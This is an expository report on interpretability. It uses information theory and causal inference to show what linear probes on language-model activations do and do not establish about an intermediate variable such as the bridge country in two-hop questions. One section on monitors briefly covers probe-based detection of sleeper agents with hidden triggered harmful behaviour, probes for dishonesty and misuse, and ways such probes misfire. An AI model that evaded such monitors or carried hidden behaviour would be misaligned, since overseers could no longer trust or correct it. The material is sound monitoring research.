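# How much information about a model's internal variable survives from activation to probe reading to output

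## The variable, the activation, the probe reading and the output

Large language models are neural networks that predict text one piece at a time. Interpretability research studies what these networks compute between input and output. Some of this research looks for intermediate quantities, the values that a sensible procedure for a task would work out on the way to the answer. Researchers often look for such a quantity by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts it from the network's internal numbers. They may also change those numbers and see how this affects the answer.

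A probe can recover a quantity from a model's activations, and those activations can drive the output, even when the quantity does not explain the output. Deciding what a researcher must measure before concluding that it does requires both information theory and causal inference.

### A question with an unwritten middle answer

To complete the prompt "The capital of the country where Machu Picchu stands is", someone who did not know the answer outright would go from Machu Picchu to Peru and from Peru to Lima. The word "Peru" appears in neither the prompt nor the correct reply. (The Eiffel Tower would be a worse example because it stands in the capital, so a model could get from the tower to Paris without identifying the country.) Researchers call such a question two-hop and its middle answer the bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats each hop as a function, so the answer is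 r₁(r₀(Machu Picchu)), where r₀ takes a landmark to its country and r₁ takes a country to its capital.

The intermediate variable, V, is the country. Its value is Peru for this prompt and Egypt for the same prompt about the Great Pyramid. The procedure defines V independently of the network, so anyone with an atlas can find its value for every prompt without running a model. A model might take the same two steps, or it might have learned to map the ruin directly to the city. *Layer-Order Inversion* starts from the observation that it remains unclear which happens.

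At least some models show evidence of the steps. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports signs that Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, infers the country in puzzles that pair places with capitals but never name the country. For *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 two-hop questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate answer and half with a country. Their automated method found a group of internal features for the intermediate answer in 97 of the questions. Because a feature's label does not show what the feature does in the model, they also turned these features down and up, and the probability of the correct answer fell and rose accordingly.

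### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a token's place in the sequence is its token position. At each position the model keeps a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, known as the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

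h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream once attention has made its addition. Attention moves information between positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. At the bottom of the stack the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the top, a fixed matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

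The activation, H, is the residual-stream vector at one chosen layer and position, such as halfway up the stack at the prompt's last word, "is". The output, Y, is either the token "Lima" or the whole set of next-token probabilities. In models of this kind, the vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so the vector at the word "country" cannot hold anything about Peru, because the name of the ruin comes later in the prompt. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that lower layers resolve the first hop and upper layers use the result for the second, so a researcher who looks too low in the stack will miss the country.

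### The probe and what it returns

A linear probe for the country multiplies H by a matrix W with one row per country, adds a constant to each result, and converts the results to probabilities:

R = softmax(WH + b).

To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts whose country is known, stores H for each, and adjusts W and b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The language model stays fixed. The probe reading, R, is what the trained probe returns for a single activation. For the Machu Picchu prompt, a good probe puts most of its probability on Peru.

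For a yes-or-no property, one row is enough, and the reading is one number. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses such scores for harmfulness and dishonesty, where a score above zero counts as a sign of the unwanted property. The simplest probe compared in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores over every token of a user's prompt. V is decodable from H when a probe of a stated kind predicts V on a stated set of fresh prompts. The finding must include both the kind of probe and the set of prompts, since changing either can change the result.

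Accuracy is the usual measure of a probe. Information theory offers another, which applies to any pair among V, H, R and Y. The entropy of V is the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks, in bits:

S(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

(Textbooks usually write entropy with the letter H, which here stands for the activation.) If a set of prompts covers sixteen countries equally often, the entropy of V is 4 bits. The mutual information between V and R is the part of that uncertainty which the reading removes:

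I(V;R) = S(V) − S(V|R).

If the reading always narrows the country down to four equally likely candidates, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reading carries 2 bits about the country. If V and R are independent, it carries none.

This measure is symmetric, meaning R carries exactly as much information about V as V carries about R, so the number of bits doesn't show which of them, if either, produced the other. It is also an average over a set of prompts. On the Machu Picchu prompt alone, V can only be Peru, so its entropy is zero and R can't carry any information about it. The claim that an activation carries two bits about the country therefore always depends on the set of prompts and how often each country appears in it.

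### The reading is a side branch

Papers tend to present the variable, activation, probe reading and output in that order, which follows the steps of an argument rather than a path through the model.

The prompt determines V through geography and H through the model's lower layers. The researcher copies H into the probe, which returns R. The model's remaining layers take H, along with the vectors at other positions, and produce Y. R doesn't affect Y, so if someone changed the reading to Egypt, the model would still answer "Lima". The atlas's label doesn't affect H either, because the model receives only the words of the prompt.

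Information can also reach the output without passing through H. The vector at "is" is one of several at its layer, and attention in the upper layers can still retrieve information from the position of "Machu Picchu". A model could therefore answer correctly even if the vector at "is" held no information about Peru.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a signal that tracks a decision without affecting it to a scoreboard. A probe reading is always a scoreboard in this sense, by construction, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the part of H that the probe reads is one too. Anthropic ran such an experiment on a Claude model that had silently picked a sport. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for soccer with an equally strong one for rugby, the model reported rugby, so the pattern did affect the output.

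Probe readings do have consequences in practice, through routes outside a single run of the network. In the system that Kramár and colleagues describe, a score above a set threshold can trigger a safeguard in place of the normal continuation, so the user sees a different result even though the probe has changed nothing inside the network. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trains models against a probe's score, so the score helps to shape the weights, which shape every later H and Y. Researchers also add a probe's weight vector to activations as a direction, but the output then changes because of their edit to H, not because of the reading.

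### Carried, readable, used

A sentence such as "the model works out that the country is Peru" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

Saying that a model represents a variable V, here a country, may mean that the activation H carries information about V. In that case, I(V;H) across the set of prompts is above zero, and ideally close to the full entropy of V. This is a statistical property that doesn't depend on any probe. It may also mean that a probe can read V from H, so that the probe reading R predicts the country on prompts outside the training set. Or it may mean that the model uses the information about V in H to produce its output, so that the output would change if that information were different.

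Testing the last claim requires an intervention, which means setting part of the network's computation to a chosen value and letting the rest run. One could run the Great Pyramid prompt, store its vector at the chosen layer and position, and substitute it for H during the Machu Picchu run. In causal notation, the resulting output probabilities are p(Y | do(H := h̃)), where h̃ is the stored vector. If the answer changes from Lima to Cairo, H affects the answer, but showing that the country information caused the change, rather than something else in the stored vector, takes finer tests. Editing the prompt changes the activations at every later position and layer at once, so it can't isolate the effect of H.

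If a probe predicts V better than chance on fresh prompts, the activation must carry V on those prompts, because H is the probe's only input. The other inferences between the claims are unsafe. A probe may be too simple to extract what is there, so Barez and colleagues list "low accuracy, therefore not encoded" among the misuses of probing. They also point out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Probing therefore shows that a model could use some information, but not whether it does. In *The Hittite problem*, Arora illustrates this gap with a spy who collects a foreign government's encrypted letters and trains a model to guess its decisions from them. The guesses may be excellent even though the spy still has no idea who is in charge of what.

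Anthropic's full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives a clear example of the gap between what a readout shows and what affects the output. It reads activations without a trained probe, by listing the words that each activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. The researchers gave a model passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and set four kinds of task. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all four. They then swapped the internal pattern for that language with the pattern for another. When the model had to name the language, or a famous author who wrote in it, the answer followed the swap almost every time. When it had to continue the passage, or detect a sentence in a foreign language, the swap made almost no difference. The result shows that, on eight passages,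 the model made almost no use of this readable copy of the information for the last two tasks. It must still have used some information about the language to continue a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line for refusal, a model's declining of a request. Researchers who can predict refusal from a layer's activations may say that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes the rate of refusal, they may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* mechanism. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes a similar division in philosophy. It counts an internal state as representing a feature if the state carries information about the feature,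 the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The second condition differs from readability because it concerns what the system itself can exploit, whereas a probe is trained separately and is not part of the system.

### From two links to a third

A link is any measured relation between two of V, H, R and Y. The inference at issue is that when two links share a member, their other two members are also linked. This inference has three versions, which work under different conditions.

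The statistical version concerns only association. The probe reading (R) carries information about both the country (V) and the answer (Y). Whether V and Y must then carry information about each other depends on how much information R shares with each, since R might share some of its bits with V and different ones with Y.

In the causal version, each link is an effect. Changing the landmark changes H's information about the country, and changing H changes the answer, so H's information about the country changes the answer. This conclusion may not follow, because the two experiments may change different parts of H, which is a vector with thousands of entries.

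The remaining version connects a simple description, the two-step procedure, to a detailed description of the network. Part of H matches the country in the procedure, and the upper layers match the step from country to capital, so the procedure describes the network. However, matches that were established separately may not fit together.

A single argument can shift from a claim about a probe's accuracy to a claim about the algorithm the model runs. Joshi and colleagues find that interpretability papers often describe purely associational evidence in causal language.

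### Explanations and monitors

The distinction matters in practice because developers and researchers use probe readings in two ways. One is to explain an output, for example by saying that the model answered "Lima" because it had computed "Peru". This explanation requires the output to depend on what the probe reads, which a probe alone cannot show.

The other use is monitoring. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), language-model agent systems increasingly rely on probes to flag malicious requests before the agent acts, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now deployed against misuse of Gemini. Monitoring a model requires much less information than explaining it. Barez and colleagues cite the detection of sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. Simple linear probes separated triggered from ordinary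 inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance, without anyone needing to know how the behaviour arises.

A monitor needs the probe reading to track the variable on the inputs it will meet, but the reading can be less reliable than it appears. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set. Such probes are at least partly detecting vocabulary that usually accompanies harm. A country probe could fail in the same way if it had learned the names of famous ruins. It would return Peru for Machu Picchu every time but give no useful reading for a site outside its training set.

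## How much information must survive when two links are joined

A researcher records three quantities, A, B and C, on the same set of prompts. She knows how many bits A shares with B and how many B shares with C, and wants to know how many A shares with C. Information theory gives an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is guaranteed only if A and C are independent once B is known. The lower bound always holds, but it is zero for many choices of B.

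Both limits assume that the two links are measured on the same set of prompts, so neither can be used to combine one team's probe results on famous ruins with another team's test of the model's answers on obscure villages.

### The ceiling: the data processing inequality

The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Its condition is that A and C are independent given B. In other words, for someone who already knows B, learning A is no further help in predicting C. Textbooks call three such quantities a Markov chain and write A → B → C. It follows that

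I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B) and I(A;C) ≤ I(B;C).

The proof is short. Let I(A;C|B) stand for the information that C gives about A to someone who already knows B. The information that B and C together give about A then splits in two ways, depending on which of them comes first:

I(A;B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

The condition makes I(A;C|B) zero, so I(A;B) equals I(A;C) plus a term that cannot be negative. Exchanging A and C gives the other inequality. Xie adds in *Data-processing, Fano* that I(A;C) equals I(A;B) exactly when B provides no further information about A once C is known. Processing can therefore preserve all the information about A. For instance, the number of heads in a series of coin tosses carries as much information about the coin's bias as the full list of tosses.

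The theorem doesn't require the chain to run in a particular direction. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, notes that a Markov chain read backwards is still a Markov chain. According to *On Study of Mutual Information and its Estimation Methods* (2021), a fork, A ← B → C, also meets the condition. The activation feeds both the probe reading and the output, so the three form such a fork.

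Among V, H, R and Y, the condition holds for some triples and fails for others:

| Outer pair | Middle quantity | Does the ceiling apply? |
|---|---|---|
| R and Y | H | Yes. R is a function of H, so anyone who knows H can work out R |
| V and R | H | Yes, on fresh prompts. The probe receives nothing except H |
| V and Y | H, taken as all positions of a layer | Yes, for the next token. The upper layers receive nothing else |
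| V and Y | H, taken as one position | Not in general. Attention can bring the country to the output from elsewhere |
| V and Y | R | Not in general. The output does not pass through the reading |
| R and Y | V | Only if, for a given V, the probe's errors are unrelated to the model's |

The ceiling on the information V and Y share can fail when H is the vector at a single position, which is what researchers often probe. If that position holds no information about the country and the upper layers get it from another position, I(V;H) is zero, but V and Y may still share all 4 bits of a set with sixteen countries. To restore the condition, H must include the vectors at every position in that layer. Even then, the condition holds only for the next token. When the model generates a second token, its lower layers run again at the new position, and their attention can use the prompt's lower-layer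 vectors directly, bypassing H.

An exercise from Trinity College Dublin shows that a middle quantity with k possible values passes on at most log k of information, whatever lies on either side of it. A probe that returns only yes or no therefore carries at most 1 bit about which of sixteen countries is involved, however much information the activation holds. The limit applies to anyone who relies on the reading, but not to the model.

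### A floor that needs no causal assumption

The ceiling is compatible with nothing getting through at all. To show that something must get through, start from the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows C. It cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about A and B together:

S(A|C) ≤ S(A,B|C) = S(B|C) + S(A|B,C) ≤ S(B|C) + S(A|B).

The first step holds because a pair is at least as uncertain as either of its members. The last holds because forgetting C cannot, on average, make A more certain. Delsol, Rioul and colleagues (2023), in *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction*, prove the resulting inequality, which amounts to a detour: one can predict A from C by way of B, and the uncertainties of the two stages add up. Subtracting both ends from S(A), and writing S(B|C) as S(B) − I(B;C), gives

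I(A;C) ≥ I(A;B) + I(B;C) − S(B).

Coeurjolly, Drouilhet and Robineau (2016) state the limit in this form for discrete variables in *Normalized information-based divergences*. The derivation does not depend on the causal relations among the variables or on A and C being independent given B.

If the bits of B that A accounts for and those that C accounts for add up to more than B contains, some of those bits must overlap. For the same reason, if one person has read 70 pages of a 100-page book and another has read 60, they have both read at least 30 of the same pages.

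The floor is useful when B has little entropy. Let B be the country, which has sixteen equally frequent values and therefore 4 bits of entropy. If the reading carries 3.5 bits about the country and the output carries 3, the reading and the output share at least 2.5 bits.

The floor is usually uninformative when B is a whole activation. If 1,024 equally frequent prompts each produce a different H, the entropy of H is 10 bits. With sixteen countries and one capital each, V and Y can each share at most 4 bits with H. The floor is then at most 4 + 4 − 10 = −2 bits, which rules nothing out because mutual information is never negative.

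A much smaller case shows that when the formula gives a floor of zero, the actual value of I(V;Y) can be zero too. Let H consist of two independent fair bits, with V equal to the first and Y equal to the second. I(V;H) and I(H;Y) are each 1 bit and S(H) is 2 bits, so the floor is zero. I(V;Y) is also zero because the two bits are independent.

Suppose every prompt names either Machu Picchu or the Great Pyramid and asks, in English or in French, whether the site is old. The model replies "yes" or "oui". An activation might hold both the site's country and the language of the question. A probe could then read the country perfectly, and the same activation could completely determine the reply, even though the country had no bearing on it. Both links would be as strong as links to a one-bit quantity can be, but the probe reading would carry no information about the reply.

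### Reading and output that are each right nine times in ten

The result is better when the middle variable V is a single bit. Suppose V is whether the country is in Africa, which is true for half the prompts. The reading R is the probe's yes-or-no guess, and Y is whether the capital in the model's output is African. R and Y each match V on 90% of prompts, and each one's errors are split equally between the two values of V.

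For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the entropy formula becomes

s(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

For a fair bit copied with error rate δ, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the information that the copy retains as 1 − s(δ). Here s(0.1) is 0.469, so each link carries 0.531 bits. The floor for R and Y is therefore 0.531 + 0.531 − 1 = 0.062 bits. How much they really share depends on which prompts the errors fall on:

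| Errors of the reading and the output | How often R and Y agree | Bits they share |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same prompt | 80% | 1 − s(0.20) = 0.278 |
| Independent of each other, given V | 82% | 1 − s(0.18) = 0.320 |
| Always on the same prompts | 100% | 1.000 |

If their errors are independent, R and Y are both right on 81% of prompts (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82%. If their errors never coincide, R alone is wrong on 10% of prompts and Y alone is wrong on another 10%, so they agree on the remaining 80%. Agreement cannot be lower than this, because two error rates of 10% can affect at most 20% of prompts.

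All three values lie well above 0.062 because the floor uses only numbers of bits, which do not record where the errors fall. Keeping the terms that the derivation dropped turns the inequality into an equation:

I(A;C) = I(A;B) + I(B;C) − S(B) + S(B|A,C) + I(A;C|B).

For independent errors, the last term is zero. The term before it is 0.258 bits, mostly because a disagreement between the reading and the output doesn't show which is wrong. Adding the floor of 0.062 bits gives 0.320. If the errors never coincide, the two terms are 0.200 and 0.016, and the total is 0.278. The floor is exact only when A and C together determine B and are independent given B.

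When the errors always coincide, R and Y share a full bit, although neither shares more than 0.531 bits with V. The ceiling fails here because R and Y are not independent given V. A similar pattern is quite plausible in a language model. If the lower layers compute the wrong country for a ruin, a probe on the resulting activation may return that country, and the upper layers may output its capital. The reading then tracks the country the model represents, right or wrong, more closely than it tracks the true country. A researcher who compares only R with V would count those prompts as failures of the probe.

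### The same question for correlations

The entropy floor is no help when the middle quantity is a real number, such as a probe's unrounded score, because the entropy of a continuous quantity is infinite. Correlation has limits that still work. If A and B have correlation a, and B and C have correlation b, then the correlation of A and C lies between

ab − √((1−a²)(1−b²)) and ab + √((1−a²)(1−b²)).

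Erdil's *when is correlation transitive* proves this by splitting A and C each into a part proportional to B and a remainder. With all three quantities rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, A = aB + √(1−a²)·A′ and C = bB + √(1−b²)·C′, where the remainders A′ and C′ are uncorrelated with B. The correlation of A and C is then ab plus √((1−a²)(1−b²)) times the correlation of A′ and C′, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

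For positive a and b, the lower limit is above zero exactly when a² + b² > 1, a condition that also appears in R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*. Two equal correlations must therefore exceed about 0.71 to guarantee a positive third. A reader's comment on Giles's *Correlation Isn't Necessarily Transitive* (2015) gives an example at this boundary. If A and C are independent with equal variance and B is their sum, A and C each have a correlation of about 0.71 with B and zero correlation with each other. This example is a continuous analogue of the activation made of two independent bits.

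In the 90% example, coding yes as 1 and no as −1 gives each link a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The squares sum to 1.28, which is more than 1, so the reading and the output must correlate positively, with a correlation between 0.28 and 1. Independent errors give the product ab = 0.64, and errors that never coincide give 0.60. These yes-or-no quantities cannot have a correlation as low as 0.28, because that would mean 64% agreement and two 10% error rates guarantee at least 80%. Gaussian quantities can attain 0.28.

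Erdil also shows that the third correlation is ab on average for "generic" variables, meaning that the three rescaled variables are vectors drawn independently and uniformly from a sphere. The remainders then have no tendency to line up, so correlation shrinks quickly when links are joined. Two correlations of 0.3 give an expected third correlation of 0.09.

The assumption is unlikely to hold for readings and outputs, because the network computes both from the same activation. Erdil agrees, in reply to a comment, that a model of what drives the correlations can do better than the product. The product is still a useful reference value. In his example, two correlations are 0.5 and the third is 0.4, well above the expected 0.25, which he takes as some evidence that all three variables share another factor. If the correlation between a reading and an output exceeded ab, that would similarly suggest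 that they share something besides V, such as errors from earlier layers.

### From accuracy to bits

Papers usually report a probe's accuracy, and the limits need bits. Fano's inequality connects the two. Suppose V has k possible values and a guess based on some evidence is wrong with probability p. Then

S(V | evidence) ≤ s(p) + p log₂(k−1).

The proof splits the uncertainty that remains after the guess into two parts. There are at most s(p) bits of uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. When it is wrong, which happens a fraction p of the time, there are at most log₂(k−1) bits of uncertainty about which of the other k − 1 values is the true one.

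For sixteen equally frequent countries and 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.469 + 0.1 × 3.907 = 0.860 bits. The probe's guess therefore carries at least 4 − 0.860 = 3.14 of the 4 bits. If the model also names the right capital on 90% of the same prompts, its output carries at least 3.14 bits about the country too. The reading and the output must share at least 3.14 + 3.14 − 4 = 2.28 bits. The same accuracies guaranteed only 0.062 shared bits out of 1 when V was a yes-or-no property, because 90% accuracy is a much weaker result with one possible wrong answer than with fifteen.

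Fano's inequality also limits accuracy when the number of bits is known. If an activation carries 2 bits about the sixteen countries, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, and s(p) + p log₂ 15 reaches 2 only when p is about 0.29, so no probe can be right on more than about 71% of prompts. Xie notes that the inequality is sharp when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong values, so a reading with 2 bits could achieve 71%. But a reading that always narrows the country down to four equally likely candidates also carries 2 bits, and its best guess is right only 25% of the time. So although a probe's accuracy guarantees a minimum number of bits, a reading can carry that many bits and be much less accurate.

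### How noise lowers the ceiling

If the link from B to C is noisy, and the noise is unrelated to A, the ceiling becomes lower. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the stronger version as

I(A;C) ≤ η · I(A;B),

where η, the contraction coefficient, depends only on the noisy link and is below 1 for many such links. For a bit that flips with probability δ, η is (1−2δ)².

In the 90% example with independent errors, the link from V to the output acts like a channel that flips a bit with probability 0.1, so η is 0.64. The ordinary upper bound on the information the reading and the output share is 0.531 bits. The stronger bound is 0.64 × 0.531 = 0.340 bits, close to the true value of 0.320. Contraction accumulates along a chain, so after five such links at most 0.64⁵, or about 11%, of the original information remains.

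Information need not fade in this way from layer to layer of a network, because a trained network normally adds no noise between its layers. Randomness enters when the system draws a token from the output probabilities. A deterministic step whose result varies at all has a contraction coefficient of 1, because A could be exactly what the step preserves. Contraction applies to the link between V and Y only if the researcher treats the model's errors as noise and has reason to think they are unrelated to the probe's errors. When the errors always coincide, the reading and the output share a full bit, far more than the formula's 0.340 bits.

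### Why the bits are hard to measure

The examples so far have used bit counts calculated from stated probabilities. For a real activation, which has thousands of continuous values, the quantities in the formulas can be infinite or uninformative.

A continuous quantity shares infinite information with itself because its exact value has unlimited decimal places (MIT OpenCourseWare). Two successive layers with continuous activations also share infinite information if the later layer is a one-to-one function of the earlier one. Bian and Bollt (2025) study a related difficulty with conditional mutual information in *The problem of infinite information flow*, where two quantities fully determine a third.

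Researchers can avoid infinities by considering only I(V;H), which cannot exceed the entropy of V, but I(V;H) can take the same value almost everywhere. A one-to-one transformation leaves mutual information unchanged, so I(V;H) stays the same across a layer that only rearranges its input. If every prompt in the set has a distinct activation at a given layer, H identifies the prompt, which determines the country, so I(V;H) at that layer equals S(V), the full 4 bits. An untrained network with random weights can reach the same value, since it too may give each prompt a distinct activation.

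Two common remedies are to add a little noise to the activations or to sort them into bins. Either makes the results finite, but they then depend on the chosen noise level or bin width. For a Gaussian signal with variance 1 and added Gaussian noise, the signal and its noisy copy share ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. That is 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for σ = 0.01. The result grows without limit as σ approaches zero, even though the network stays the same.

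Estimates from limited data are also biased. Suppose a researcher counts how often each country occurs with each distinct activation, and no activation occurs twice. Every activation then appears to predict its country perfectly, and the estimate is the full 4 bits. Shuffling the country labels at random would not change this estimate, so it results from having too few prompts to fill the space and is not evidence about the network.

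The usual alternative is to train a probe and measure its loss on fresh prompts. For each prompt the loss is −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct country. On average this is at least as large as the true uncertainty S(V|H), and therefore

I(V;H) ≥ S(V) − average loss.

For example, if the country has 4 bits of entropy and the probe's average loss is 0.5 bits, the activation and the reading each carry at least 3.5 bits about the country. A finite test set adds some sampling error, but shuffled labels no longer produce a spurious 4 bits, because a probe cannot predict random labels on fresh prompts.

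Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show how far such estimates depend on the probe. They took a speech model with 24 layers and tried to predict which of 76 words a recording contained. Because they treated each layer as a whole, the data processing inequality applies, and information about the word cannot increase from one layer to the next. But their linear probe's estimate peaked in the middle layers. A small neural network probe gave higher estimates than the linear probe, and retraining all the remaining layers of the model as a probe gave the highest. Choi and colleagues conclude that the middle layers made the information easier for a linear probe to extract, which increased the usable information but did not recover any that had been lost.

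The loss also depends on the probe's confidence, so an accurate probe can have a high loss. For example, a country probe might be right with complete certainty on 90% of prompts and give the true country a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ on the other 10%. Its average loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5 bits, so the estimate based on it is −1 bit. Fano's inequality, applied to the same probe's guesses, still guarantees 3.14 bits. A researcher can report the higher of the two results, or recalibrate the probe's probabilities before measuring the loss.

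A probe's loss gives a minimum for the information present, so researchers can use it to calculate the floor but not the ceiling. If two such estimates show that the reading carries at least 3.5 bits about the country and the output at least 3, the two must share at least 2.5 bits, and better probes could only raise that minimum. But if a linear probe extracts 1 bit about the country from an entire layer, more than 1 bit may still reach the output, because the layer may hold all 4 bits in a form that the next layers can decode but the probe cannot.

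## What a probe reading says about an activation

Probes often predict a variable better from a network's later layers than from its earlier ones. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear probe after each block of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels picked the wrong category for 99% of validation images. The error rate was 77% halfway through the network and 31% after the last block. Yet each block computes its output only from the previous block's output, so by the data processing inequality, no block's output can hold more information about the category than the pixels do.

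Alain and Bengio argue that a network changes the form of the information but not the amount. They print a picture of a lion beside an image file written out as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information than the picture, but only the picture would help a person recognize the lion and escape.

This also explains why Choi and colleagues' linear probes improved up to the middle layers of a speech model. A probe at a single position is different, because attention can bring new information about the country to that position from the name of the ruin.

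### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing ought to mean estimating I(V;H), the mutual information between a variable and a representation. A probe's loss on fresh examples gives a minimum for it, and they show how far below the true value that minimum lies:

S(V) − average loss = I(V;H) − D,

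where D is the extra loss that arises because the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence). D is never negative, so the best estimate comes from the probe with the lowest loss, however large that probe is.

Hewitt and Liang asked in 2019 whether a probe's high accuracy shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since the mutual information I(V;H) is the same in both cases.

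Their definition has an awkward consequence. BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors. One could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the data processing inequality applies in both directions:

I(V; sentence) ≥ I(V; BERT's vectors) ≥ I(V; sentence).

BERT's activation for a sentence must carry as much mutual information about the label as the sentence itself does. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well sentences determine their labels, which is a fact about language, and would reveal nothing about BERT. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) notes that giving every sentence a unique whole number would preserve just as much mutual information, and concludes that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing.

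Real probes can miss information that an activation contains, as Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show. They estimated how much information about a word's part of speech is in vectors from BERT and from fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. They did this in eleven languages, training 50 neural network probes for each estimate and keeping the best. BERT's estimate was higher in only five languages, and its largest advantage was 0.27 bits, in Korean. In Turkish its estimate was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. The true value for BERT cannot be lower, because BERT's vector identifies the word and fastText's vector depends only on the word. With a limited training set, the probes had failed to extract all the information in BERT's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should rigorously define ease of extraction, but they did not attempt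 a definition.

### Information that a stated class of probes can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had by then proposed a definition that depends on the observer. A researcher first fixes a class F of predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about V is the lowest average loss that any member of the class can reach:

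S_F(V|H) = min over f in F of the average of −log₂ f(V|H).

S_F(V) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The usable information is the difference:

I_F(H→V) = S_F(V) − S_F(V|H).

Xu and colleagues call usable information predictive V-information, where V is the class of predictors. This report calls the class F because V already stands for the variable. They require F to include predictors that ignore their input, which keeps usable information from being negative. If F contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a certain class of linear predictors of a numerical variable, it equals the variance that linear regression explains.

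A layer can increase the information that a linear probe can use. For example, suppose H consists of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and V is whether they are equal. H determines V, so I(V;H) is 1 bit. But the linear probe with the lowest loss gives both answers a probability of one half for every input, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is 1 when they are equal and −1 when they are not, so a linear probe can then extract the full bit.

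Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text determine each other, given unlimited computation, so they carry the same mutual information about, say, the sender's plans. For any realistic reader, decryption raises the usable information from almost nothing. The data processing inequality still holds for mutual information, although Xu and colleagues describe this increase in usable information as a violation of it. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), a useful feature only makes existing information more usable and creates no new information.

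Usable information also depends on direction, which the arrow in the formula indicates. When a function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, a class of fast algorithms can predict the output well from the input but can barely predict the input from the output.

The definition also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that if the predictors' log-probabilities stay within a fixed range, the estimation error has an upper bound that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound is looser for more complex classes of predictors, so a large neural network probe needs more data than a linear one.

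### A probe that has seen only so many examples

Usable information depends on the best predictor in a class, regardless of how many examples it would take to find that predictor. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, add the amount of data to the definition. They treat a probe as a Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability distribution over its possible parameters and updates it on a set d of labelled examples. Let q(v|d) be the probability it then gives to the value v. Its average loss, weighted by how often each value really occurs, is

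S_d(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ q(v|d).

Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in this loss when the agent also sees H:

I_d(H→V) = S_d(V) − S_d(V|H).

Because this is a difference between two losses, it can be negative. Suppose V and another quantity A are independent fair coin tosses, and an agent that has seen no data believes they match with probability 2/3. Without A, its loss on V is 1 bit. With A, its loss is ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.085 bits. A provides 1 − 1.085 = −0.085 bits because the agent relies on a relationship that doesn't exist.

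Pimentel and Cotterell prove that Bayesian information does not obey the data processing inequality, so processing an activation can increase or decrease the information the agent gets from it. In the example with two numbers, a flexible probe could eventually learn to compare them, but it would need fewer examples if an earlier layer had already multiplied them.

Under some technical conditions, Bayesian information converges to mutual information as the amount of data grows, if the agent's possible beliefs include the true relationship. If they do not, it converges to usable information for the agent's class.

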